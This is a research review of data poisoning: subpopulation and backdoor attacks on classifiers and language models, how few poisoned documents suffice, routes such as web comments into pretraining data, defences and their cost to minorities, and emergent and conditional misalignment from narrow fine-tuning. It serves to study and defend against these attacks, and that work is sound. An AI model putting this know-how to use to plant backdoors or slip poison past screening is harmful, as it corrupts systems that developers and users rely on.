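A defender who drops premise 3 and distrusts the majority faces the problem from Kearns and Li's proof, that two opposite truths can produce the same training data. If 20 examples of some rare kind of message are labeled "spam" and 20 are labeled "legitimate", either set could be the poison, and the other groups' examples don't help determine which. A learner that dismissed every unusual pattern as poison would also be wrong about minorities whose unusual patterns are genuine.

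The argument does not apply if the defender has information from outside the training set. Jagielski and colleagues suggest using a diverse, carefully annotated set of validation examples, which could reveal which of the two labels is correct. But the defender would have to know which groups to include.

### Do neural networks decide group by group?

The proof draws on earlier theory by Vitaly Feldman, which shows that premise 2 holds for several kinds of model. One is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input from the labels of the most similar training examples. The premise is still a conjecture for neural networks, with some experimental support.

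On CIFAR-10, the worst-hit group lost 43 points of accuracy at α = 0.5, when honest examples outnumbered the poison two to one, and 74 points at both α = 1 and α = 2. Jagielski and colleagues did not see any group's accuracy fall to zero at any rate. If the network took a majority vote within each group, the poison would have no effect below α = 1, and above it the network would get every member of the group wrong. The results may differ from this because the clusters do not match the groups that the network actually distinguishes, so some members follow the poison and others do not.

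A weaker version of the premise, that a network's predictions within a cluster tend to change together, has better support. Jagielski and colleagues used gradient matching to target 30 images at a time. When all 30 came from one cluster, the attack changed the predictions for 13% of them on average, compared with 7% when they were chosen at random from one class.

*Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) treats the premise as a matter of degree. Training involves random choices, so over many training runs the model gives each label to a training example x with some probability. A randomly drawn member of x's group has its own label probabilities, found the same way. The learner is "δ-local" if the two sets of probabilities never differ by more than δ. With δ = 0, the learner treats all members alike, and flipping more than half of the group's labels changes its prediction for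 every member.

They did not measure δ in real networks, but their attacks test whether it is small. They flipped labels in annotated groups until wrong labels outnumbered correct ones two to one, which should have been more than enough to cause serious damage if δ were small. This did almost nothing in the smallest groups. The average damage was 4 points on CivilComments, a set of online comments to be classified as toxic or not, and 9 points on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The networks apparently did not treat a few hundred photographs of, say, slim, pale, older people with blond hair as a separate group.

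The attacks did more damage when the group's defining features were explicit in the data. When the group made up 3% of the training examples, the largest model lost up to 80 points on Adult, where race, sex and education are columns in the table. It lost about 25 points on CelebA, where the model has to infer such traits from pixels.

These results weaken the impossibility argument for very small groups, where it predicts that attacks need the fewest poisoned points. They also show that an attacker cannot freely choose his victims. A cluster built from the model's own features comes closer to satisfying the argument's premise, but it may not match any group of people he wants to harm. Jagielski and colleagues found that their face clusters followed rough trends, such as containing mostly older white men, with exceptions.

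### What makes a group vulnerable

In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) studied linear classifiers, where it is easier to see what makes some groups harder to poison. They defined a group's difficulty as the number of poisoned examples needed to make the model misclassify half of the group, divided by the number of clean training examples. They attacked 12,317 groups in artificial two-dimensional data and 2,736 groups in the Adult dataset, using stronger attacks than label flipping.

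Nearly every group was easy to attack when the two classes overlapped heavily, but difficulty varied widely when the classes were well separated. In one well-separated dataset, attacking the easiest group required poison equal to about 5% of the training data, and attacking the hardest required about 36%.

What Rose and colleagues call the loss difference was the best predictor of how hard a group was to attack, while group size and the clean model's accuracy on the group did not predict difficulty. The loss difference compares the ordinary clean model with the best-fitting linear classifier that gets at least half of the group wrong, and measures how much worse that classifier fits the clean training data. If the difference is small, the attacker can move the boundary past the group without making the model fit the rest of the data much worse. If the group is surrounded by other examples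 with the same label, the boundary cannot reach it without getting those wrong too, and training on those examples moves the boundary back.

The loss difference thus measures how separable a group is for a given model. It also explains why an attacker needs more poisoned examples when the attack causes more collateral damage. Rose and colleagues attacked one group twice, steering the model towards a different classifier each time. They needed 87 poisoned examples for the classifier that fitted the clean data well and 647 for the one that fitted it badly.

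A group's vulnerability is much harder to predict from a description of its members. In the Adult data, an attack on women in clerical jobs listed as "unmarried" needed poison equal to 2% of the training data, or about 300 examples, while an attack on those listed as "not in family" needed 7%, or about 1,100. The two groups were of similar size, and the clean model classified both perfectly.

Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues did find a link between group size and damage in neural networks. On CivilComments, average damage was 48 points for a group of 314 comments and 79 points for a group of 5,541. This conflicts less with the earlier result than it seems to, because Rose and colleagues counted how much poison was needed to cause a fixed amount of damage, while Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues scaled the poison to the group. The smaller group received about 200 wrong labels and the larger one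 about 3,700, so the larger group's labels could influence the whole model more.

The main finding of *Fragile Giants* is that larger models were generally more vulnerable across 1,626 poisoning experiments. The table shows how much higher the average target damage was in the largest model than in the smallest.

| Data | Models | One wrong label per correct one | Two wrong labels per correct one |
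|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Logistic regression and small neural networks | 82% higher | 89% higher |
| CivilComments | Four BERT language models | 27% higher | 45% higher |
| CelebA | Three ResNet image models | No difference | 22% higher |

Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues suggest that a large model can bend its boundary around the poisoned group, while the neighbouring examples hold a small model's boundary in place. Their results by group size fit this explanation. Poisoning failed against the smallest groups and worked against the largest in every model, but the models differed on the groups in between. On a group of 314 non-toxic comments that mentioned Buddhists, the smallest model lost 2 points and a larger one lost 82.

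Jagielski and colleagues saw the same pattern on UTKFace, using one network. Average damage in the five worst groups was 13 points when they retrained only the last layer, with about 8,000 parameters, and 39 points when they retrained all 134 million parameters. The fully retrained network was also more accurate to begin with, so it had more accuracy to lose.

Later work does not settle whether the trend continues in much larger models. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025), a position paper, argues that it should, because honest data points lie far apart in a model with many parameters, which lets poisoners act unnoticed. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) poisoned language models to favour particular public figures and succeeded for more of these figures in a model with 27 billion parameters than in models with 12 or 4 billion. But *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026)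 found no consistent link between size and vulnerability to poisoning in 12 language models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Both experiments changed what a model writes rather than making it misclassify a group, so neither directly repeats the 2024 tests.

A defender who can test his own model may not need a general rule. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that information from a clean model is enough to tell which individual inputs are easy to poison and which are hard. It proposes that defenders find the most vulnerable inputs in advance and protect those first. The loss difference might similarly identify vulnerable groups, but Rose and colleagues tested it only on linear models.

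### Defences, and their cost to honest minorities

Jagielski and colleagues tested four existing defences. Two of them, TRIM and SEVER, are designed to stop indiscriminate poisoning. TRIM drops the examples that the model fits worst, and SEVER drops those with unusual effects on training. The experiments gave these two defences an advantage by supplying the exact number of poisoned examples.

In four badly damaged UTKFace groups at α = 2, TRIM cut the average damage from 33 points to 12, and SEVER cut it to about 18. TRIM's effect varied between groups, removing all the damage in one and slightly increasing it in another. On the film reviews, TRIM helped little or not at all.

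In a small artificial example of how TRIM can fail, Jagielski and colleagues added 30 poisoned points to a group of 20 genuine ones. The model learned the poisoned label, so the genuine points fitted worst and TRIM removed them. The attack did more damage with the defence than without it. This illustrates the impossibility argument, since TRIM identifies poison only by its disagreement with the majority.

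The other two defences, activation clustering and spectral signatures, look in a network's features for small, anomalous sets of examples like those a backdoor might produce. The table shows their results on the most damaged group in each of two datasets.

| Data | Defence | Poison found | Training data removed | Target damage before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | Activation clustering | 100% | 26% | 22, then 19 points |
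| UTKFace | Spectral signatures | 45% | 15% | 22, then 29 points |
| IMDB | Activation clustering | 45% | 31% | 51, then 48 points |
| IMDB | Spectral signatures | 13% | 15% | 51, then 52 points |

On IMDB, spectral signatures removed 15% of the training data and 13% of the poison, so deleting examples at random would have worked about as well. On UTKFace, activation clustering found every poisoned image, but the model's performance on the targeted group barely improved because the defence also removed a quarter of the training set, leaving too little good data for the group.

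In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured which groups lose honest training examples when a defence removes poison. They tested EPIC, which removes examples whose effect on the model differs from that of most others. In Waterbirds, a dataset of photographs of land birds and water birds, the rarest group was water birds on land. In CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair, it was blond men. EPIC removed nearly all the poison, but it removed honest examples of the rarest group at about the same rate.

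In a backdoor test on CelebA, accuracy on the group the model classified least accurately was 41% with EPIC, and 55% when the researchers stopped EPIC from removing legitimate minority examples. Overall accuracy was 94% in both cases, so a defender who checked only that figure would have missed the drop. In a subpopulation attack on Waterbirds, the difference was smaller, 55% with EPIC and 59% with the change, and may be partly chance because each experiment had only three runs.

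Conversely, methods that protect minority groups can amplify poison. Just Train Twice, for example, trains a model, finds the examples the model gets wrong, and gives them more weight in a second round of training. These examples often come from rare groups, but poison is hard to fit too. In the subpopulation attack on Waterbirds, the method gave extra weight to 98% of the poison, 95% of the examples from the rarest group and 5% of those from common groups. The attack targeted a common group and used too little poison to outnumber it. It did almost no harm when the researchers kept the method from amplifying the poison, but with amplification the target group lost 31% of its accuracy and overall accuracy fell from 91% to 66%.

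Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also proved that, under some assumptions, certain poisoned examples fit the model worse than any unpoisoned minority does. Any cutoff that gives extra weight to the minority then gives it to the poison too. Under the same assumptions, a defender who removes examples could set the cutoff between the two, removing the poison and keeping the minority. EPIC's results suggest that real data rarely leave such a gap.

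They suggest comparing new training data with a small trusted set that contains enough examples of every group, but acknowledge that such a set may be hard to collect and keep free of poison. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) recommends measuring a screening method's false alarms separately for each honest group. A screen that discards 2% of all honest examples could discard every example from a group that makes up 1% of the data.

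## Poisoning language models on a trigger or a topic

Poisoning aimed at a group of inputs works best when the model already separates that group from other inputs, but the inputs an attacker cares about may not form such a group. A backdoor avoids this problem because the attacker creates the group by marking inputs with a trigger, such as a meaningless string of characters.

In the spam filter with 100 unrelated kinds of message, an attacker had to outweigh the correctly labeled examples of the kind he targeted. A message with a trigger in effect belongs to a 101st kind, which has no correctly labeled examples because nobody else writes that string, so the attacker needs only enough poison for the model to learn the pattern. Ordinary messages can keep their old labels, since none of them contains the trigger.

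A backdoor works only if someone puts the trigger into the input. This is easy for spammers, who write their own messages. It is much harder for someone who wants a chatbot to mislead other people, because a person asking about a headache won't type a meaningless string. A common word would appear in more people's questions, but it would also set off the backdoor by accident and might reveal it.

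Sometimes the trigger can come from the model's own answer. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) describes backdoors that respond to an ordinary but infrequent word that the model tends to write when a user asks about certain topics, such as volcanoes or unused bank accounts. Once the word is in the conversation, it can set off the backdoor, although neither the attacker nor the user typed it. The attacker gives up some control, because the attack reaches only people who happen to ask about those topics.

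### How many poisoned documents a backdoor takes

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Developers first pretrain it on a huge amount of text, mostly from the web, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples that show how it should respond to users. An attacker might poison the data at either stage.

Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text. This would make larger models harder to poison, because they train on more text. To control 0.1% of 260 billion tokens, for example, an attacker would have to supply 260 million tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining 72 models. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training text to teach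 it to write gibberish after a trigger. The table shows what share of the training text 250 documents made up for each model size, at the standard amount of about 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Training text, in tokens | Share from 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

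The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 and 500 at every model size. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted a rise of 50 as a noticeable loss of quality, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Without the trigger, the models wrote coherent text.

One possible explanation is that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which makes up for the extra clean text. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the attack also worked about equally well when Souly and colleagues trained models of the same size on half or double the usual amount of text. It probably also matters that no clean document contains the trigger, so adding clean text makes the poison rarer without contradicting it.

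In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German. They resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. The model did not switch languages on ordinary prompts. After a burst of heavily poisoned data, it sometimes responded to strings that resembled the trigger, but it soon stopped as training continued on clean text.

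The pattern also held in fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to switch languages more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. Llama 3.1, a smaller open model, learned to comply with harmful requests only when they contained the trigger, and a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference. In curves that Souly and colleagues fitted to the results, the number of poisoned examples needed grows roughly like log log n, where n is the dataset size. As n goes from 1,000 to 100,000, log log n rises only from 1.9 to 2.4.

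The number of poisoned examples an attack needs seems to depend on what the model has to learn. *SilentCall* (2026) studied a backdoor that made an agent, a language model that can operate other software, issue a hidden command. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, the model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, whatever share of the data they made up, but it commonly did from about 1,000. If the poisoned examples outnumbered the harmless ones, the agent issued the command even without the trigger, so a defender could catch it without knowing what the trigger was.

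*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined how a model with 8 billion parameters internally processes a harmless trigger that its developers had planted to switch its output from English to French. In the middle and later layers, simple classifiers applied to the model's internal features still classified the language as English, even though the model was about to write French. The trigger's signal apparently travels separately from the features that the model normally uses to represent language. This may help explain why such a backdoor does not affect ordinary text, and it means that a defender who searched those layers for signs of French would find none.

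### What the 250 documents do not show

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish and language switching for pretraining because both are easy to measure before a model has learned to follow instructions. Both behaviours are also easy to notice. A backdoor that inserted a subtle flaw into code or slightly biased a model's advice might need many more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues leave open whether the number grows with the complexity of the behaviour.

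Souly and colleagues also did not show that a backdoor from pretraining would survive everything developers do to a model before releasing it. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. They then fine-tuned poisoned models on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and similar fine-tuning almost eliminated it in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. But these examples directly countered the planted behaviour, and a real defender may not know which behaviour to counter. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier study in which backdoors survived safety training, especially in larger models, but its researchers had not planted them during pretraining.

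### Aiming at a topic

An attacker who poisons a model on a topic or a name needs no access to users' conversations, because users ask about vaccines, politicians and companies on their own. But the training data already contain unpoisoned text about the subject, and the poison has to compete with it. Topics also have no clear boundaries. A question about a vaccine's side effects may also be about immunology, travel or a drug company's share price.

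Some triggers fall between a meaningless string and a topic. Souly and colleagues mention writing style, sentence structure and references to future events. They add that a trigger could be a way of writing shared by one social group, and such a backdoor would be an attack on that group.

In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) poisoned a guard classifier, which screens requests to a language model. The poisoned classifier wrongly flagged an average of 77.8% of harmless questions on the chosen subjects and 4.7% on others, and the effect spread somewhat to related subjects.

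PoisonForge, the benchmark by Sun and colleagues, tests attacks that target a task instead of a subject. In its main test, the attacker wants the model to include chosen content in every poem it writes from a title, and in nothing else. A user triggers the attack just by asking for such a poem. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned 12 models on 1,000 ordinary examples and ten poisoned ones. In half of the configurations the content was a fixed string, such as "Guatemala", and in the other half it was any member of a category, such as any country in Central America.

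When each poisoned example contained the content five times, fixed strings appeared in 50% to 65% of the poems. Rates for categories varied much more: 78% for years, 59% for locations, 51% for animals and 13% for people's names. The models learned a general rule for years, using an average of 39 different years when the ten poisoned examples contained only seven. Most of the years they used were not in the poison. For names, they mostly repeated the two or three that were in the poison. An attacker can therefore plant a whole category from a few examples if the category is compact, but may otherwise be limited to planting a single name.

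The attack's success depended heavily on the conditions. Averaged over all configurations, it succeeded 39% of the time on poems, but only 22% and 12% on two story-writing tasks, which gave the model more material it had to use. Most of the tests used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. The success rate averaged 43% with LoRA and 5% when Sun and colleagues retrained all the parameters.

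Little of the planted content leaked into other tasks. It appeared in 0.47% of answers on average, and in at most 6.6% for any one model and configuration. Scores on three general benchmarks changed by an average of one percentage point. But an average over 50 varied tasks could hide greater leakage into the few tasks most like the target. Searching for the planted words would also miss other changes, such as the broad misbehaviour that narrow fine-tuning sometimes causes.

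### Poison in examples about something else

*Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) showed that inspecting every training example on a subject may not be enough to protect a model from poisoning on that subject. The attack targeted reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The attacker altered only these steps, in ten of 1,000 training examples, and left the questions and correct final answers unchanged. The ten examples were chemistry problems, but their altered reasoning mentioned the attacker's subject in passing.

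The table shows how often a model with 14 billion parameters then did what the attacker wanted when asked about that subject.

| The attacker's goal | Subject related to the altered examples | Unrelated subject |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend a product | 79% (a chemistry textbook) | 69% (a service that hides users' internet addresses) |
| Repeat a false claim | 43% (about a class of chemical compounds) | 22% (about how anonymous such a service makes its users) |

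False claims were harder to plant than recommendations, probably because they contradicted what the model had learned in pretraining, while a recommendation for a nonexistent textbook did not. Letting the model reason for longer did not reliably correct the false claim. The attack's success rate fell by 12 percentage points as the reasoning limit rose from 512 to 2,048 tokens, but the error returned at higher limits.

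In tests on related subjects, such as physics and mathematics, the planted content never appeared in the answers to 100 questions. This suggests the attack was narrowly targeted, though 100 questions are too few to rule out the content appearing in one or two percent of answers. Questions on the most closely related subjects would be a harder test.

General benchmarks did not reveal the attack. As the share of poison rose from zero to 2% in one test, benchmark scores stayed about the same while the attack's success rate rose from 0% to over 80%. In the product test on the unrelated subject, the poisoned model scored higher than the same model before any reasoning training, with 88.2% against 78.0% on a set of mathematics problems and 51.0% against 39.4% on graduate-level science questions. These gains come from the training as a whole, so they don't show that the poison itself did no harm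 to the scores. They would still have given a developer who looked only at the benchmarks a reason to keep the poisoned dataset.

Later training on clean data did little to remove the planted behaviour. Three more passes through an equally large set of clean examples lowered the success rate from 81% to 80%. Chaudhari and colleagues also used a strong language model to check the training examples for inconsistent reasoning. At a setting where it wrongly rejected 14% of the clean examples, it caught only 18% of the poisoned examples in which the attacker had blended the new reasoning in smoothly.

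False medical claims can be similarly hard to notice. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that altering 1.1% of a model's weights was enough to plant incorrect biomedical facts, and that the model performed as well as before on other biomedical tasks. The study tested 1,025 incorrect facts. The attacker edited the parameters directly, which Vassilev and colleagues would call model poisoning. The result shows that a false claim can stay confined to its subject, but the study didn't measure how much poisoned text it would take to plant one.

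### Whether outsiders can reach the training data

An outsider who wants to poison fine-tuning data can publish a dataset and hope that developers use it. Chaudhari and colleagues list several public reasoning datasets with thousands of downloads a month, the most popular with 76,000. A newcomer would first have to earn developers' trust, and better benchmark scores would help.

Pretraining data come from so many websites that an attacker has more places to put his text, but he doesn't know which pages a developer will use. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* examined a broader route, public comments on ordinary web pages. The study estimated the chance that a comment aimed at a randomly chosen page would end up in a training set as

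P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

At a rate of 0.13%, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the training set would have to try about 190,000 pages, most of which would have no comment section. The study concludes that automated commenting could do this. Advertisements would not work, because the usual web crawlers do not include their content in the text they save.

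The 0.13% is an estimate from simulated comments, since posting real ones could have harmed the websites. It may be too high, because many sites have protections against automated comments that the researchers could not see from the saved pages. It also depends on one openly published set of filters, and other developers may filter more or less strictly.

Combining this estimate with the figure of 250 documents is also misleading. The comments in the simulation averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, much of it gibberish. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. In the study's tests, rewriting removed gibberish attacks but kept about two thirds of the false claims written in natural language. Rewriting would therefore stop the gibberish attacks for which 250 documents are known to be enough. Nobody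 knows how many documents an attack using false claims in natural language would need.

The propaganda study tested natural-language poison on small models by training them on texts that favoured one company over a competitor, such as one car maker over another. It measured how often the models assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring that company than to the same statement with the names swapped. The smallest amount of poison used was 0.001% of the training text. For the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, that is about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of the length used in the simulation. If the attacker succeeded on 0.13% of pages, placing that many comments would mean trying nearly eight million pages.

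This amount raised the largest model's preference for the favoured company from 52.5% to 63.7%. Fine-tuning on clean instructions lowered it to 53.6%, compared with 51.3% for a clean model given the same fine-tuning. A hundred times as much poison left a similar difference of 2.6 percentage points. At the highest dose, the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect after fine-tuning, and the two largest kept less than 15%. An outsider can plausibly get text into pretraining data, but in these tests little of its effect on a topic remained after fine-tuning.

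## When narrow poisoning changes behaviour elsewhere

The recommendations and false claims that attackers planted in language models mostly stayed on the chosen subjects. In other fine-tuning experiments, however, training on one narrow kind of bad example made models give harmful answers on subjects absent from the examples. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means contrary to human values, such as malicious or dangerous. If poisoning routinely had this effect, attackers could not keep the damage narrow, however carefully they chose their examples.

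### Insecure code and harmful advice

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming. Each request was paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention. The trained model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). On eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, 20% of its answers were misaligned. A second language model judged the answers, and only coherent ones could count as misaligned.

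The experiment had two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code, but users requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither made the model broadly misaligned on the eight questions, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that secretly giving users flawed code implies bad intentions, while giving it to a teacher who asks for it does not.

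These were fine-tuning experiments, not covert attacks. The researchers ran the training themselves, every example in the main dataset was bad, and nobody was trying to keep the harm narrow or hide it from a defender. A poisoner who slips examples into someone else's dataset would normally control only a small part of it.

The size of the effect varies a great deal. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on the same insecure code, and only 4% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Training on bad legal, medical or security advice raised the figure to between 20% and 26%. The figure was 0.1% before training and 1.3% after training on secure code, so some of the 4% may come from fine-tuning on code, whether or not the code is flawed. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues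 (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that training on chemistry answers from a public question-and-answer site caused some broad misalignment even when readers had rated the answers best, though the worst-rated answers caused more.

Seemingly unimportant features of the data, such as the length of answers, can also change the result. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 14 billion parameters alternately on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and more risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, risky advice could misalign the model again.

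### A narrow solution and a broad one

A model trained only on bad medical answers can fit them in at least two ways. It can learn to give bad answers about medicine or about everything. The examples alone give no reason to prefer the narrow solution.

Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, investigated why training finds the broad solution. As Kaczér and colleagues summarise the work, the broad solution takes smaller changes to the model's parameters and is more stable. The two solutions also correspond to different directions in the model's internal features, so a narrow one does exist. Training avoided the broad solution when Soligo and colleagues added a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

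total loss = loss on the training examples + λ × drift.

Drift is how far the model's predicted probabilities have moved from the original model's, and λ sets the weight of the penalty on it. A little more training without the penalty undid the suppression and made the misbehaviour broad again.

Kaczér and colleagues tested a similar penalty as a defence. They also tried mixing in ordinary questions with good answers, in an amount equal to 5% of the bad data. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers from the 7-billion-parameter model, first on general questions and then on questions from the training subject.

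| Bad examples | No countermeasure | Drift penalty | 5% ordinary examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 general, 51.6 in subject | 0.4 general, 25.7 in subject | 0.6 general, 51.7 in subject |
| Legal advice | 25.3 general, 22.7 in subject | 2.2 general, 8.7 in subject | 2.3 general, 21.2 in subject |
| Medical advice | 19.8 general, 51.7 in subject | 1.6 general, 35.8 in subject | 4.4 general, 52.0 in subject |
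| Security advice | 26.3 general, 16.8 in subject | 2.0 general, 6.6 in subject | 1.4 general, 17.2 in subject |

Each figure comes from a single training run. The low rates within the legal and security subjects are partly due to incoherent answers, which made up 32% and 44% of the total without a countermeasure.

The drift penalty also weakened the misbehaviour within the subject, probably because this version measured drift on the bad examples. The ordinary examples removed most of the misalignment on general questions but left the misbehaviour within the subject almost unchanged.

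An attacker who controls only data cannot add the penalty that Soligo and colleagues used to keep the outcome narrow, but good examples on other subjects can have much the same effect. In a real poisoning attack, the victim would already be training on plenty of them. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary conversations and found that GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight usual questions, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. The most dramatic spread of misalignment therefore came from training sets very unlike those in a real poisoning attack.

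### Misbehaviour that depends on context

Betley and colleagues also trained a version of the model on examples in which the answer contained insecure code only when the request included a trigger. It misbehaved mainly when the trigger was present. In a later experiment, which Dubiński and colleagues repeated, the training data combined 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions that used a distinctive format and had answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography. When a question used the format, the trained GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to the eight general questions were misaligned. Without the format, it behaved normally.

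A trigger can thus limit which inputs cause misbehaviour without limiting the topics affected. Once the format appeared, the model gave harmful answers on topics unrelated to anyone's biography. This is still a narrow attack under the damage formulas, since the model answers inputs without the trigger as it did before.

Dubiński and colleagues found that training can create similar triggers without anyone planning them, a result they call conditional misalignment. The models that had seemed safe after training on mixed data became misaligned when a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of the conversation) told them to format answers as Python text, even though the questions were about everyday matters.

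| Insecure code in the mix | GPT-4o with the Python instruction | GPT-4.1 with the Python instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% misaligned | 31.2% misaligned |
| 90% | 25.0% misaligned | 43.3% misaligned |

Without the instruction, GPT-4o's misbehaviour rate stayed below 0.4% and GPT-4.1's at or below about 2% in every mix with up to 90% insecure code. Diluting the insecure code nearly removed the misbehaviour from ordinary conversations. With the instruction, though, cutting the insecure code from 90% to 20% made little difference for GPT-4o.

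In another experiment, the good and bad examples were much more alike. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on 6,000 recipes, in which the dishes with fish or seafood contained a poisonous ingredient and the others were safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o showed no misalignment on the usual questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, and 4.3% were misaligned when the question about quick money concerned the maritime industry. For GPT-4.1, the main text reports no misalignment on the usual questions at any proportion of poisonous recipes, but the appendix shows some on several of them with only 10%.

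Two other common remedies also left conditional misalignment. One is to continue training on good conversations. After 10,000 of these, a GPT-4o model first trained on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but 0.41% of its answers were misaligned with the Python instruction. The remaining effect is real but small and may matter little in practice.

The other remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that explains the bad behaviour. This is meant to stop the model from carrying the behaviour over to conversations without the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the Hitler examples with an instruction to adopt unexpected characters when role-playing. In most runs, the model then gave its name as Hitler nearly every time the instruction was present and almost never without it. An instruction never to adopt unexpected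 characters could also bring the name back. The results varied widely between runs, and a different inoculation prompt worked much better, so the experiment shows that the behaviour can return but not how often to expect it.

Even the control dataset of insecure code for teaching caused some misalignment in GPT-4.1. The model looked safe on the usual questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions came with a note about preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect.

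### Measuring damage when any question is possible

The formula for collateral damage uses the error rate on all inputs the attacker did not choose. For a spam filter, these are the rest of the day's messages, each of which has a correct label. Nobody can list all the questions people might ask a chatbot, and most of them have many acceptable answers and several kinds of bad ones. Researchers can therefore show that the damage stayed confined only for the questions and kinds of misbehaviour they tested, and only relative to the model they used for comparison.

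Eight questions are too few to support a general claim. If a model misbehaved on a tenth of all subjects, eight randomly chosen questions would miss all of them 43% of the time. Sampling 100 answers to each question estimates the rate for that question more precisely but covers no new subjects.

The exact wording of the questions matters too. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) added random tokens to the end of the eight questions, which left their meaning largely unchanged. The harmfulness scores for versions of the same question spanned a range 51 to 74 points wide on a 100-point scale, depending on the model. The scores are uncertain because a language model assigned them. When Li and colleagues compared a related model's ratings with human ratings on a different set of answers, the correlation was only 0.6.

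A test may also miss misalignment because it measures the wrong behaviour. Rao and colleagues found misalignment in their model with the eight questions, but a standard benchmark for compliance with harmful requests showed no strong sign of it. The model gave harmful answers to harmless questions, which that benchmark does not test.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tried to build a better measure. Their benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. It excludes items from the subject of the fine-tuning data, and it compares each model with the original. For most datasets there is also a twin trained on the same questions with good answers, which shows whether the questions alone could have caused the change. If a behaviour appears in a share r of answers before fine-tuning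 and r′ afterwards, its shift is

(r′ − r) / (1 − r).

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means every answer shows the behaviour after fine-tuning. The same percentage-point increase gives a larger shift when the behaviour was already common. A rise from 60% to 70% gives a shift of 0.25, while a rise from 0% to 10% gives 0.10. This inflates the figures for deception, which appeared in 46% to 70% of answers before fine-tuning.

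Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets each. Averaged over the models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the usual eight questions but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. The questions gave a good idea of the overall size of the change, but not of which behaviours had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight measured behaviours.

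The average shift ranged from 0.565 in one model to 0.001 in another. Model size did not explain the difference. The most affected model had also lost nearly seven percentage points on general ability tests, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. The least affected model has an unusual architecture, and the fine-tuning method could change only part of it. Each combination had only one training run, so these comparisons give little indication of how much the results vary by chance.

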